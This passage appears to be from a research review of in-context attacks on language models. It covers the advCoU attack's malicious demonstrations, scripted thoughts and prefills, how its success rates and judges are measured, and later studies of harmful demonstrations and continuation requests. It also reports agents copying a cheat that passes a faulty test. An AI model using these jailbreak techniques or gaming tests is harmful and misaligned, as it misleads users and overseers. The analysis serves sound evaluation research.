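The second half of the prompt is the actual test, in which the questioner endorses a false sum from the test set and asks for an opinion. The prompt repeats the earlier instructions, then ends with the assistant's name and the opening of an internal thought. This short prefill leads the model to write a thought before it answers, and the simplest continuation is to copy the thought in the example. The prefill doesn't commit the model to agreeing, but it makes an immediate refusal awkward because the reply has already started as private reasoning.

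### Instruction or demonstration?

Mo and colleagues call the malicious demonstration and the internal thoughts the two critical ingredients of advCoU, and they say the attack manipulates only the demonstrations. But the instructions also appear in the second half of the prompt, directly after the real request. They specify what the model should output there, so a model could give the attacker's answer without learning anything from the example.

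No experiment in the paper removes one part of the prompt while keeping the others. The 99.9% attack success rate on false sums, averaged over 19 versions of open models, therefore measures the combined effect of the opinion, instructions, example, thought and unfinished reply.

AdvCoU succeeded 86% of the time on average across the six aspects it shares with DecodingTrust, whose older attacks succeeded 56% of the time. Mo and colleagues chose DecodingTrust prompts that rely on instructions for toxicity, stereotypes and ethics, and prompts that rely on demonstrations for fairness, privacy and robustness. The comparison does not establish what caused the gap, because the two methods also differ in wording, layout and number of examples, any of which could contribute. There is no comparison for false sums, because DecodingTrust did not test sycophancy.

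Some evidence suggests that the instructions account for much of advCoU's effect. RED-EVAL, on which advCoU is based, almost stopped working without its instructions, and DecodingTrust's weakest backdoor became far more effective on GPT-4 once an instruction described it explicitly. But GPT-4's leaks of private details in the same study show that demonstrations can work even against an instruction. We can't determine from these GPT-4 results how much each part of advCoU contributed, because Mo and colleagues tested only open models.

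Who could carry out the attack depends on whether it needs the instructions that advCoU repeats between the user's request and the model's reply. An outsider who can edit a collection of examples could insert a malicious demonstration, but would not normally control that part of the prompt. If the attack needs those instructions, it is mainly available to someone who writes the whole prompt.

It also affects how to interpret the failures. A model that supports a false sum at the user's request is following instructions. Some people would want it to object anyway, but this is a different problem from a model accepting false sums because it has seen an assistant do so. The same applies to a model that always outputs "yes" after the prompt encourages it to. The distinction matters less for toxic language or contempt for a group of people, because the model should decline in either case.

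### A comparison that would separate the parts

The basic experiment would vary the instruction and the demonstration separately. Let $A(i,d)$ be the attack success rate, where $i$ is 1 if the prompt includes the instruction to agree and 0 if it does not, and $d$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for the malicious demonstration. Then

$$\text{effect of the demonstration alone} = A(0,1) - A(0,0)$$

$$\text{effect of the instruction alone} = A(1,0) - A(0,0)$$

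$$\text{interaction} = A(1,1) - A(1,0) - A(0,1) + A(0,0)$$

A positive interaction means that the two parts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Mo and colleagues measured only $A(1,1)$.

The instruction appears in both halves of the prompt, and the scripted thought restates it, so a run without the instruction has to drop both copies and either omit the thought or make it neutral. Removing the demonstration also removes the example of the dialogue format. A harmless example of similar length can preserve the format. An unrelated question is a safer choice for this example than a true sum, because showing the assistant agreeing with the sum might still encourage agreement.

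For the false sum, these runs would separate the main influences.

| Run | Instruction to agree | Example | What the run would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | No | None | Agreement because the questioner agrees |
| Instruction only | Yes | None | Obedience |
| Format only | No | Assistant correctly answers an unrelated question | Effect of the dialogue format |
| Demonstration only | No | Assistant accepts a false sum, with no thought | Imitation |
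| Demonstration and thought | No | Assistant accepts a false sum after a thought about agreeing | What the thought adds |
| Conflict | Yes | Assistant rejects a false sum | Whether instruction or example has more influence |
| Full prompt | Yes | Assistant accepts a false sum after a thought about agreeing | The original attack |

The bare question also needs to be asked without the questioner's opinion, to check that the model knows the sum is wrong. Every run would need several different examples, because RED-EVAL's success on GPT-4 varied from three to six out of ten depending on the example question. Mo and colleagues used one example per aspect, so a result could be due to something peculiar to that example.

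Very high success rates would also make a demonstration's effect hard to measure. If the instruction alone made a model accept 99% of the false sums, adding a demonstration could raise the rate by only one point, even if the demonstration would have had a large effect by itself. Harder cases, such as a weaker instruction that permits agreement without encouraging it, would leave more room to see a difference.

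Later researchers have applied parts of this design to other tasks. Liu and colleagues paired harmful or safe content with a request to continue in the same way. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) combines harmful compliance demonstrations with benign ones to test whether both kinds contribute to one general tendency to comply.

The closest counterpart to the conflict run is in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, where Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and then up to 50 scripted assistant replies that followed a different pattern. Across 13 models, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. If the models that Mo and colleagues tested differed nearly as much, their average success rate could come from a mix of models that mostly imitated the example and models that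 mostly obeyed the instruction.

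## Measuring attack success across eight aspects of trustworthiness

Mo and colleagues tested advCoU on 19 versions of open models and reported a separate attack success rate for each aspect of trustworthiness. This is the share of test items on which a model gives the output the attacker wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is a test item, $R_i$ is the model's reply, and $J$ equals 1 if the reply meets the criterion for success and 0 otherwise. The criterion differs across aspects, so the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.5 would be alarming for agreement with false sums, but guessing produces the same score on questions with two possible answers.

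### The eight tests

Six of the eight aspects come from DecodingTrust. DecodingTrust also measures robustness to maliciously edited text and to unfamiliar material, such as questions about events after a model's training. Mo and colleagues replaced those two with hallucination and sycophancy.

The 19 versions are eight base models from the MPT, Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families, a chat or instruct version of each, and three sizes of Vicuna. Mo and colleagues published the final paper in June 2024, but all the models date from 2023. The table shows the average score over the 19 versions, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

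| Aspect | Test items | What counts as a success | advCoU | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | About 1,200 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts | No cut-off: the score is the average toxicity of the replies | 0.635 ± 0.231 | 0.302 ± 0.164 |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 statements from DecodingTrust | Agreeing with the statement | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.571 ± 0.423 |
| Ethics | 1,816 descriptions of immoral acts from ETHICS | Calling the act "not wrong" | 0.962 ± 0.130 | 0.690 ± 0.276 |
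| Hallucination | 1,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct and a made-up answer | Choosing the made-up answer | 0.513 ± 0.355 | Not tested |
| Fairness | 100 descriptions of people from Adult, an income dataset | Predicting the wrong income bracket | 0.597 ± 0.145 | 0.404 ± 0.072 |
| Sycophancy | 2,500 false sums | Agreeing with the sum | 0.999 ± 0.0002 | Not tested |
| Privacy | 1,800 questions about 18 kinds of personal information | Giving the detail requested | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.968 ± 0.079 |
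| Robustness | 800 pairs of sentences from SNLI-CAD | Giving the wrong label | 0.968 ± 0.050 | 0.401 ± 0.194 |

The standard deviations show how much the versions differed, not the precision of each measurement. Mo and colleagues read advCoU's smaller deviations on most aspects as a sign that the attack works across many models. That is partly true, but scores close to 1 have little room to vary. On toxicity and fairness, where advCoU's scores were further from 1, they varied more than DecodingTrust's.

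### Scores that a simple rule can reach

These numbers are easier to interpret alongside the score a model would get by following a simple rule and ignoring most of the question.

| Aspect | Simple rule | Score under the rule | advCoU's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Always agree | 1 | 0.999 |
| Ethics | Always answer "not wrong" | 1 | 0.962 |
| Sycophancy | Always agree | 1 | 0.999 |
| Robustness | Copy the label in the example | 1 | 0.968 |
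| Privacy | Look up the requested detail in the prompt | 1 | 0.998 |
| Toxicity | Repeat the unfinished sentence | About 0.76 | 0.635 |
| Hallucination | Guess | 0.5 | 0.513 |
| Fairness | Always answer "no" | 0.5 | 0.597 |

For stereotypes, ethics and sycophancy, every test item has the same bad answer, and the advCoU prompt gives the model that answer, so a model can score 1 by repeating it. In the robustness test, the example is a counterfactual, so a model that copies its label is always wrong. Random guessing among the three possible labels would be wrong only two-thirds of the time, so the score of 0.968 shows that the prompt had a systematic effect.

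The averages are much lower on hallucination and fairness, where the model must read the item to give the answer the attack aims for. This suggests that the models repeated a supplied answer more readily than they applied a harmful rule, but the tests also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain the gap.

A model that endorses insults about a group can still harm its users, even if it gives the same answer to every statement. But the stereotype score cannot show that a model holds stereotypes, which would mean treating some groups worse than others. Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote the 1,152 statements by inserting 24 groups into the same 48 sentences. Half of the groups commonly suffer from the stereotypes in question, and the other half serve as a comparison. A model that agrees with 99.9% of the statements agrees almost equally often about both halves.

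Some of the ethics failures may be ordinary errors that the attack did not cause. Without demonstrations or any attack, GPT-4 correctly classified 96.1% of the short scenarios in ETHICS but only 80.5% of the long ones, which can be up to six paragraphs. About 46% of the items that Mo and colleagues used were long. The open models of 2023 were mostly weaker than GPT-4, so they would probably have misclassified some of these scenarios even without an attack.

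The sycophancy prompt tells the model to agree, so a model could score 0.999 on this test and still correct a user who merely states a false opinion.

### Hallucination and fairness

The average hallucination score of 0.513 looks like guessing, but the standard deviation rules that out as a description of all 19 versions. If each had guessed on 1,000 questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about

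$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

The actual figure of 0.355 is more than 20 times as large. Some versions must have chosen the made-up answer far more than half the time, and others far less.

The order of the answers could explain part of this. In advCoU's demonstration, the correct answer is option A and the assistant chooses the made-up option B. A model that always copied the letter B would score 1 if the test questions kept that order, and about 0.5 if the researchers shuffled the answers. Mo and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the answers.

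The test's name is also slightly misleading. Hallucination usually means that a model invents false information, but here the prompt supplies the false answer and the model only has to select it.

Fairness is harder to interpret. The test set contains 50 women who earned more than $50,000 a year and 50 men who earned less. Let $w$ be the share of the women for whom the model predicts a low income, and $m$ the share of the men for whom it predicts a high one. These are the two kinds of error, so

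$$\text{ASR} = \frac{w + m}{2}$$

A perfectly accurate model scores 0. A model that always answers "no" scores 0.5, because it is wrong about every woman and right about every man. If the attack works exactly as scripted, the model predicts a low income for every woman but still judges the men on their merits. That model also scores 0.5 if it judges the men correctly.

The measure therefore cannot distinguish complete obedience to a sexist instruction from a habit of answering "no". To score 1, a model would also have to predict a high income for every low-earning man, which the scripted thought does not require. Many combinations of predictions could produce the average of 0.597. For example, the models could have predicted low incomes for all the women and high incomes for about 19% of the men. Mo and colleagues report only the combined figure. With 100 items, each version's score has a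 margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

There is a more basic difficulty. The set contains no low-earning women and no high-earning men, so it offers no way to compare how a model treats men and women with the same income. Wang, Chen and colleagues make that comparison with a measure called the equalized odds difference:

$$M_{\text{eod}} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{y}=1 \mid Y=y, \text{male}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid Y=y, \text{female}) \right|$$

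Here $Y$ is the person's true income bracket and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, with 1 for a high income. The measure is the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one among high earners and the other among low earners. When the researchers replaced balanced demonstrations with completely unbalanced ones, the measure rose from 0.12 to 0.34 for GPT-4 and from 0.057 to 0.20 for GPT-3.5. These figures are better evidence than advCoU's 0.597 that demonstrations can make predictions unfair, although they come from a different attack and different models.

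### Toxicity

Mo and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, an automated classifier that rates text from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings. The 0.635 is therefore the mean rating, not the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded. The average would be the same if every reply were moderately toxic or if about two-thirds were extremely toxic and the rest nearly harmless.

The unfinished sentences are themselves toxic, averaging 0.76 on the same scale according to Wang, Chen and colleagues. A model that only repeated them would therefore score above advCoU's average. The assistant in advCoU's demonstration repeats the unfinished sentence before completing it, and a model that imitates the format will do the same. Mo and colleagues do not say whether they removed the repeated words before scoring. If they did not, some of the measured toxicity came from the test items.

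A model may also produce toxic text without any attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each sentence and measured the share of sentences with at least one toxic continuation. This share was 100% for GPT-3, a base model that received no system message. With an ordinary system message, it was 32% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. Adversarial system messages raised these figures to 98% and 100%. Eight of the 19 versions in the advCoU study were also base models, and they may have continued toxic sentences in the same tone with little prompting.

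These percentages are not comparable with advCoU's average, and not only because they are rates rather than means. A reply that a model gives only 1% of the time has a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 25 attempts.

### Privacy

advCoU's privacy prompt lists the phone numbers and never asks the model to keep them secret, so a score of 0.998 mainly shows that the models could read the numbers from the prompt.

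The test also cannot show whether a model has memorised personal information during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues took the dataset's names and email addresses from the Enron collection, but generated the phone numbers, passwords and other details at random. A randomly generated phone number was not in any model's training data, so a model can only get it from the prompt.

In a separate test of memorised data, they showed each model the 200 tokens that preceded an email address in an original Enron message and asked it to continue. GPT-3.5 produced the correct address only 5.2% of the time and GPT-4 only 3.2%. A high score for retrieving details from a prompt is therefore weak evidence of leakage from training data.

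Retrieving information from the prompt can still be a privacy failure, for example if an assistant has one customer's details in its context and reveals them to another customer. To test for that, the prompt has to establish that the information is confidential, as DecodingTrust does with a system message. The DecodingTrust baseline reached 0.968 on the open models, which left advCoU almost no room to do better. The baseline's score is more informative than advCoU's because the baseline combined an instruction to protect the information with demonstrations of leaking it.

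### The average score

Mo and colleagues average the scores for the six aspects that advCoU shares with DecodingTrust, and report 0.860 for advCoU and 0.556 for DecodingTrust. This average mixes a mean toxicity rating with five success rates. It also gives the 100 fairness items the same weight as the 1,816 ethics items. Removing toxicity raises both averages but hardly changes the difference between them.

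| Aspects included | advCoU | DecodingTrust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.860 | 0.556 | 0.304 |
| All except toxicity | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.298 |
| All except robustness | 0.838 | 0.587 | 0.251 |
| All except toxicity and robustness | 0.889 | 0.658 | 0.231 |

Robustness matters more to the comparison, and its baseline is hardly an attack. The baseline uses the DecodingTrust setup, which shows the model 16 ordinary examples and then one counterfactual. Wang, Chen and colleagues had found that this setup raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, compared with no examples, from 74% to 85% on one half of SNLI-CAD and from 75% to 88% on the other. The baseline score of 0.401 may therefore come largely from mistakes that the open models would have made anyway.

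AdvCoU, by contrast, includes an instruction to always output one particular label. The difference of 0.567 on this aspect is the largest of the six, and that instruction probably accounts for much of it.

### The missing control

None of the advCoU scores comes with an attack-free control, a run in which the same models answer the same items under an ordinary prompt. Without one, there is no way to calculate what the attack added:

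$$\text{effect of the attack} = \text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{no attack}}$$

DecodingTrust's ethics tests show how much this can matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge immoral acts, first with a plain prompt and then with an added instruction encouraging the answer "not wrong". Mo and colleagues later used this instruction as their ethics baseline. The second dataset, Jiminy Cricket, contains scenes from text-based games. The figures are the percentages of immoral acts the model accepted.

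| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | With the instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ETHICS | 6.0 | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4, ETHICS | 4.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-3.5, Jiminy Cricket | 44.5 | 61.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4, Jiminy Cricket | 35.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |

The instruction had almost the same effect on GPT-3.5 in both Jiminy Cricket and ETHICS, although its success rate was three times as high on Jiminy Cricket. Another instruction, which told GPT-4 that it was an immoral assistant, had a success rate of 16.0% on Jiminy Cricket. The model had accepted 35.0% of the acts without this instruction, so adding it made the model accept fewer.

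The problem extends beyond this benchmark. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an evaluation of attacks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. With no attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of them. Many of the requests weren't harmful, and in the political activities category, only one in ten clearly broke the rule it was supposed to test.

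Even when the requests are harmful, a fair control needs the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each with no attack, using a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best attack in the original evaluation, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reached 88%. The two figures come from slightly different automated judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that repetition accounted for much of the apparent success. Mo and colleagues used a setting with almost no randomness, so this problem probably does not affect advCoU's scores.

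The right control also differs between aspects. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind advCoU, tested four language diffusion models. These models fill in a masked reply in a flexible order instead of writing it from left to right, so an attacker can plant text after the reply as well as before it. With no planted text, the models gave harmful answers to at most 3% of requests but disclosed private information in 31% to 55% of cases. Short misleading passages on both sides of the reply raised the disclosure rate to 94–96%, an increase of 41 to 65 percentage points depending on the model.

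For advCoU, the effect on false sums is probably large, since even models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion can usually recognise a false sum when no one endorses it. The effect on privacy may be close to zero, because most models will repeat a phone number from a list unless the prompt suggests they shouldn't.

### Deciding whether a reply is a failure

Most of advCoU's tests have a fixed set of answers, so a program can look for a word such as "yes" or "not wrong". Mo and colleagues instructed some models to include these words so that the program could find them. The program doesn't check the rest of the reply, so if a model wrote "I agree" because the prompt demanded it and then argued against a stereotype, the reply could still count as a successful attack.

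Studies of harmful compliance demonstrations have no such list of answers, so judging whether a free-form reply is harmful requires another method. The usual methods have different weaknesses.

The simplest method is to detect refusals with a classifier and count every other reply as compliance. The resulting compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, can overstate the danger because it includes replies that change the subject, contain no useful information or make no sense. Classifiers that match phrases can also understate the danger, for instance by counting a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then answers.

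On tasks with a correct answer, the error rate depends on how researchers count refusals. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), a study of how compression affects a model's trustworthiness, notes that refusals lower accuracy on most of its measures and therefore reports them separately. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and refuses 40. Its error rate is 70% if refusals count as errors, 30% if they count as acceptable answers, and 50% if they are left out. Wang, Chen and colleagues left them out when they measured accuracy on ETHICS. When a prompt asks the model to reveal someone's password, however, refusing is the right answer.

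**Model judges.** Researchers often use a language model or a trained classifier to decide whether a reply is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds of judge with human majority votes on 596 replies. The trained classifier found 97.4% of the replies that people considered harmful (a recall of 0.974), but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless (a precision of 0.835). Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

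The ratio of a judge's recall to its precision equals the number of replies it flagged divided by the number people flagged. The classifier flagged about 17% more replies than people did (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17), while the chat model with the lowest recall flagged less than a tenth as many. The same replies could therefore make an attack look powerful or almost useless, depending on the judge.

A judge can also distort comparisons between models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

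$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, an attack succeeds exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to reveal the bias.

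Attacks may make replies harder to judge by changing a model's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. The judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Agreement between judges did not guarantee that they were right.

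The chance-level result probably understates judges' accuracy in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. For the same reason, the study measures false alarms much better than missed failures. It did not test adversarial demonstrations, so the size of the error on replies to advCoU or many-shot prompts is unknown.

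Human auditors can notice sarcasm, empty answers and harmful content in an unusual format, and Liu and colleagues' human audit found failures that their model judge had missed. But people also disagree with each other. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in eight versions of Gemini, reports agreement among five raters of only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were not independent of the author, so even this agreement is weak evidence that outside raters would judge the replies the same way.

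The result also depends on what the raters look for. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether a model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so they measure whether a model will help with harm more than how dangerous its answer is. Audits are also usually small. *The Granularity Gap* had people rate 73 different replies. If an audit of that size finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

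Of the eight advCoU scores, toxicity is the most exposed to these errors because it relies entirely on a classifier, Perspective API. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier has flaws and possible demographic biases, though they cite evidence that it generally agrees with people. The other seven scores depend less on a judge's assessment, and their main weakness is the content of the questions.

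### Newer benchmarks

Researchers still build tests that cover several aspects of trustworthiness, but for other purposes. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language technology, discusses DecodingTrust as well as TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark that compares more than a dozen open and proprietary models. The newer benchmarks mostly focus on a particular use or type of model.

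| Source | Scope | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) | Models that process images as well as text | Truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy |
| *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) | Compressed language models | Robustness to edited text, robustness to unfamiliar material, fairness, ethics |
| *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) | Mental health | Eight, including privacy, fairness and resistance to sycophancy |
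| *TrustLDM* (2026) | Language diffusion models | Safety, privacy, fairness |

*Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* reuses some of DecodingTrust's data but not its adversarial demonstrations. Mo, Jiang and colleagues come closer to advCoU by planting misleading text in the context, but that text is part of the reply, not an earlier example. I found no repeat of the eight-aspect test on current models, in these benchmarks or elsewhere.

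Results from the newer benchmarks cannot fill the gap, because tests with the same name often measure different things. For fairness, *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) changes the demographic details in a case and compares the model's responses, while Mo and colleagues count wrong predictions about high-earning women and low-earning men. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) defines privacy partly as recognising when a disclosure would be risky. A model could do well on that test and still output every phone number in advCoU's list, where nothing marks the numbers as private.

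## Which features of harmful demonstrations change behaviour

Harmful demonstrations put harmful text in front of a model, show an assistant producing it, and leave a place for the model to do the same. Two studies from 2026 tried to find out which of these features matter. In June, Dai and Patel's *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* varied the mix of harmful and benign examples. In August, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful text fixed and changed how the prompt presented it.

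### The same advice in two forms

Liu and colleagues tested whether narrow examples cause broad misalignment, meaning bad answers to questions unrelated to the examples. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, in training. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Afonin and colleagues later reported the same effect from examples in the prompt.

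For their own test, Liu and colleagues took harmful advice about finance and extreme sports from public datasets and drew ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject. One version of the prompt presented a set as demonstrations, with the original user requests, the assistant's harmful answers and an empty slot for the next answer. The other left out the user requests and presented the same answers, word for word, as document excerpts to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions with each set in each version.

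A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment ($a$) and coherence ($h$). An answer $y$ counted as misaligned when

$$h(y) \geq 50 \quad \text{and} \quad a(y) < 30$$

Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned, so a prompt could not score well just by making the model ramble.

| Subject | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
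|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

All ten sets produced a gap in both subjects, but its size depended heavily on the examples, ranging from 11 to 41 points in finance.

Two people also labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the sampled finance answers misaligned after demonstrations and none after documents, compared with 26.3% and 1.3% for sports. The model judge had flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned, and people agreed with 93% of its flags, so the gap between demonstrations and documents is not an artefact of the model judge.

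Some of the 64 questions were not fully unrelated, because they touched on money, danger or health. With those removed, the rates on the remaining 35 were still 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. Liu and colleagues then wrote four new prompt layouts and tried them on another 35 questions, drawn from tests designed to bring out bad traits. The gaps grew to between 51 and 68 percentage points. On a question about loneliness after a move abroad, the model gave reckless social advice after the demonstrations, but after the documents it suggested learning some of the language and meeting people gradually. None of these prompts told the model to imitate anything.

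The subject of the advice mattered too. In an earlier run with one set of examples per subject, harmful medical demonstrations led to misaligned answers 4.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for finance and 27.0% for sports.

Adding more demonstrations did not make the attack more effective. Two financial examples produced a rate of 40.6%, eight produced 39.7%, and 32 produced 9.4%, as Gemini refused more often in longer prompts. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the opposite effect. However, the researchers tested only one collection of examples and note that the decline could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt.

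### Cues to continue

The two versions of the prompt differ in several respects. The documents omit the user requests, follow an introductory header, and do not end with an empty reply. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of financial advice in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
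| Documents without the header | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. The "negative examples" label is a poor test of layout because it also warns the model against the examples, but the case reports had hardly more effect. The plain log attributed the advice to an assistant and produced only 3.9%, so attribution was not enough either. Unlike all of these, demonstrations leave the next reply for the model to write, which is probably itself a cue.

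Labels that disown an example do not always work so well. In the experiments on cheating agents, Vaid added a line to the shared file saying that an audit had reversed the decision to accept the cheat, and copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Those agents had a practical reason to copy, because the disowned code would still pass their faulty test, whereas bad investment advice does not help a model answer a question about loneliness.

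The request to continue had the largest effect. When it was added, documents that had previously had no effect changed behaviour more than the demonstrations did. Liu and colleagues next tested whether the request could cause harm without harmful text. They wrote safe excerpts on the same subjects, matched each one to a harmful excerpt within two words of its length, and ran both kinds of excerpt with and without the request on the 35 unrelated questions.

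| Excerpts | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Harmful text and the request had almost no effect separately but a large effect when combined. The interaction, calculated as for the false-sum experiment proposed earlier, is 54.3 points for finance and 52.9 for sports.

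Liu and colleagues call this effect continuation framing, meaning that the prompt presents text as behaviour to continue rather than information to consult. But they concede that ordinary instruction following could explain the same results, since an obedient model will continue whichever kind of advice it is asked to continue, good or bad. Another of their controls is consistent with this explanation. A written description of a badly behaved assistant, with no examples, produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in finance and 42.2% in sports, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for demonstrations in the same experiment.

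The researchers conclude that harmful content is necessary but not sufficient, though "necessary" may be too strong. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of individually harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its average alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The facts included no bad advice for the model to imitate, although they described a person whose advice would be bad.

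### Message roles

In the experiments so far, the harmful answers appeared as text within a prompt. Liu and colleagues also placed them in real conversation histories, either as the assistant's own earlier messages or as the output of a tool the assistant had called. The final user message contained a question, with or without a request to continue the earlier pattern. Each figure is the percentage of 105 answers that were misaligned.

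| Model and subject | Assistant messages, no request | Assistant messages, request | Tool messages, no request | Tool messages, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Without the request, a genuine record of the assistant's own misconduct barely changed either model's behaviour. This is surprising because written-out demonstrations had produced rates of 53% to 68% on Gemini with the same 35 questions, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed in other ways. One plausible reason is that a written-out dialogue ends with an incomplete pattern, while a real conversation ends with a new message from the user.

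With the request, Grok followed assistant messages and largely ignored tool messages, as its training should encourage. The difference is large but uncertain, because it rests on three sets of examples and the p-values after correction for multiple tests (0.094 for finance and 0.063 for sports) are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Gemini followed both kinds of message about equally. This result may be less informative than it looks, because the judge missed many of Gemini's bad answers. A human auditor considered all 11 sampled answers that Gemini gave after the request misaligned, but the judge had flagged only two. If nearly every answer was bad in both conditions, the role could not have made much difference to the rate of bad answers.

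A model's own apparent past is not always the most persuasive source of demonstrations. Vaid found that all 84 agents copied a cheat when a file presented it as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt.

System messages had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues took two attacks that worked on Gemini and added a system message marking the inserted text as untrusted evidence, without changing the user message. The rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40.0% and 56.2% to 0 out of 105 for each of the four combinations of attack and subject. Gemini could still use the text, since in a separate check with such system messages it extracted a code from the untrusted passage in all 64 attempts.

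Zero out of 105 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, and the attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to get around the message. The message also combined two changes, describing the text as evidence and doing so from the highest-ranking role in the conversation.

### Retrieved documents

Liu and colleagues tested whether framing also matters for documents that an application retrieves. They built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, and a search system picked eight for each of 24 queries per subject. Gemini received the same eight documents presented either as evidence or as behaviour to follow.

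When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe on questions about the documents' subject. When the prompt had an instruction to follow them, 18.8% and 54.5% were unsafe. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for sports, which may explain some of the difference between the subjects.

Misalignment spread less to unrelated questions. Of 256 finance answers, seven were misaligned when the prompt included the request to follow the examples, and none when it did not. This difference was not statistically significant after correction. In a small sports test, 11 of 22 coherent answers were misaligned. For Gemini, at least, planting harmful advice in a document collection seems to have little effect unless the prompt also asks the model to behave like its sources. An attacker could write that request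 into the documents, but the attack would then depend on prompt injection as well as on examples.

### Models without a gap

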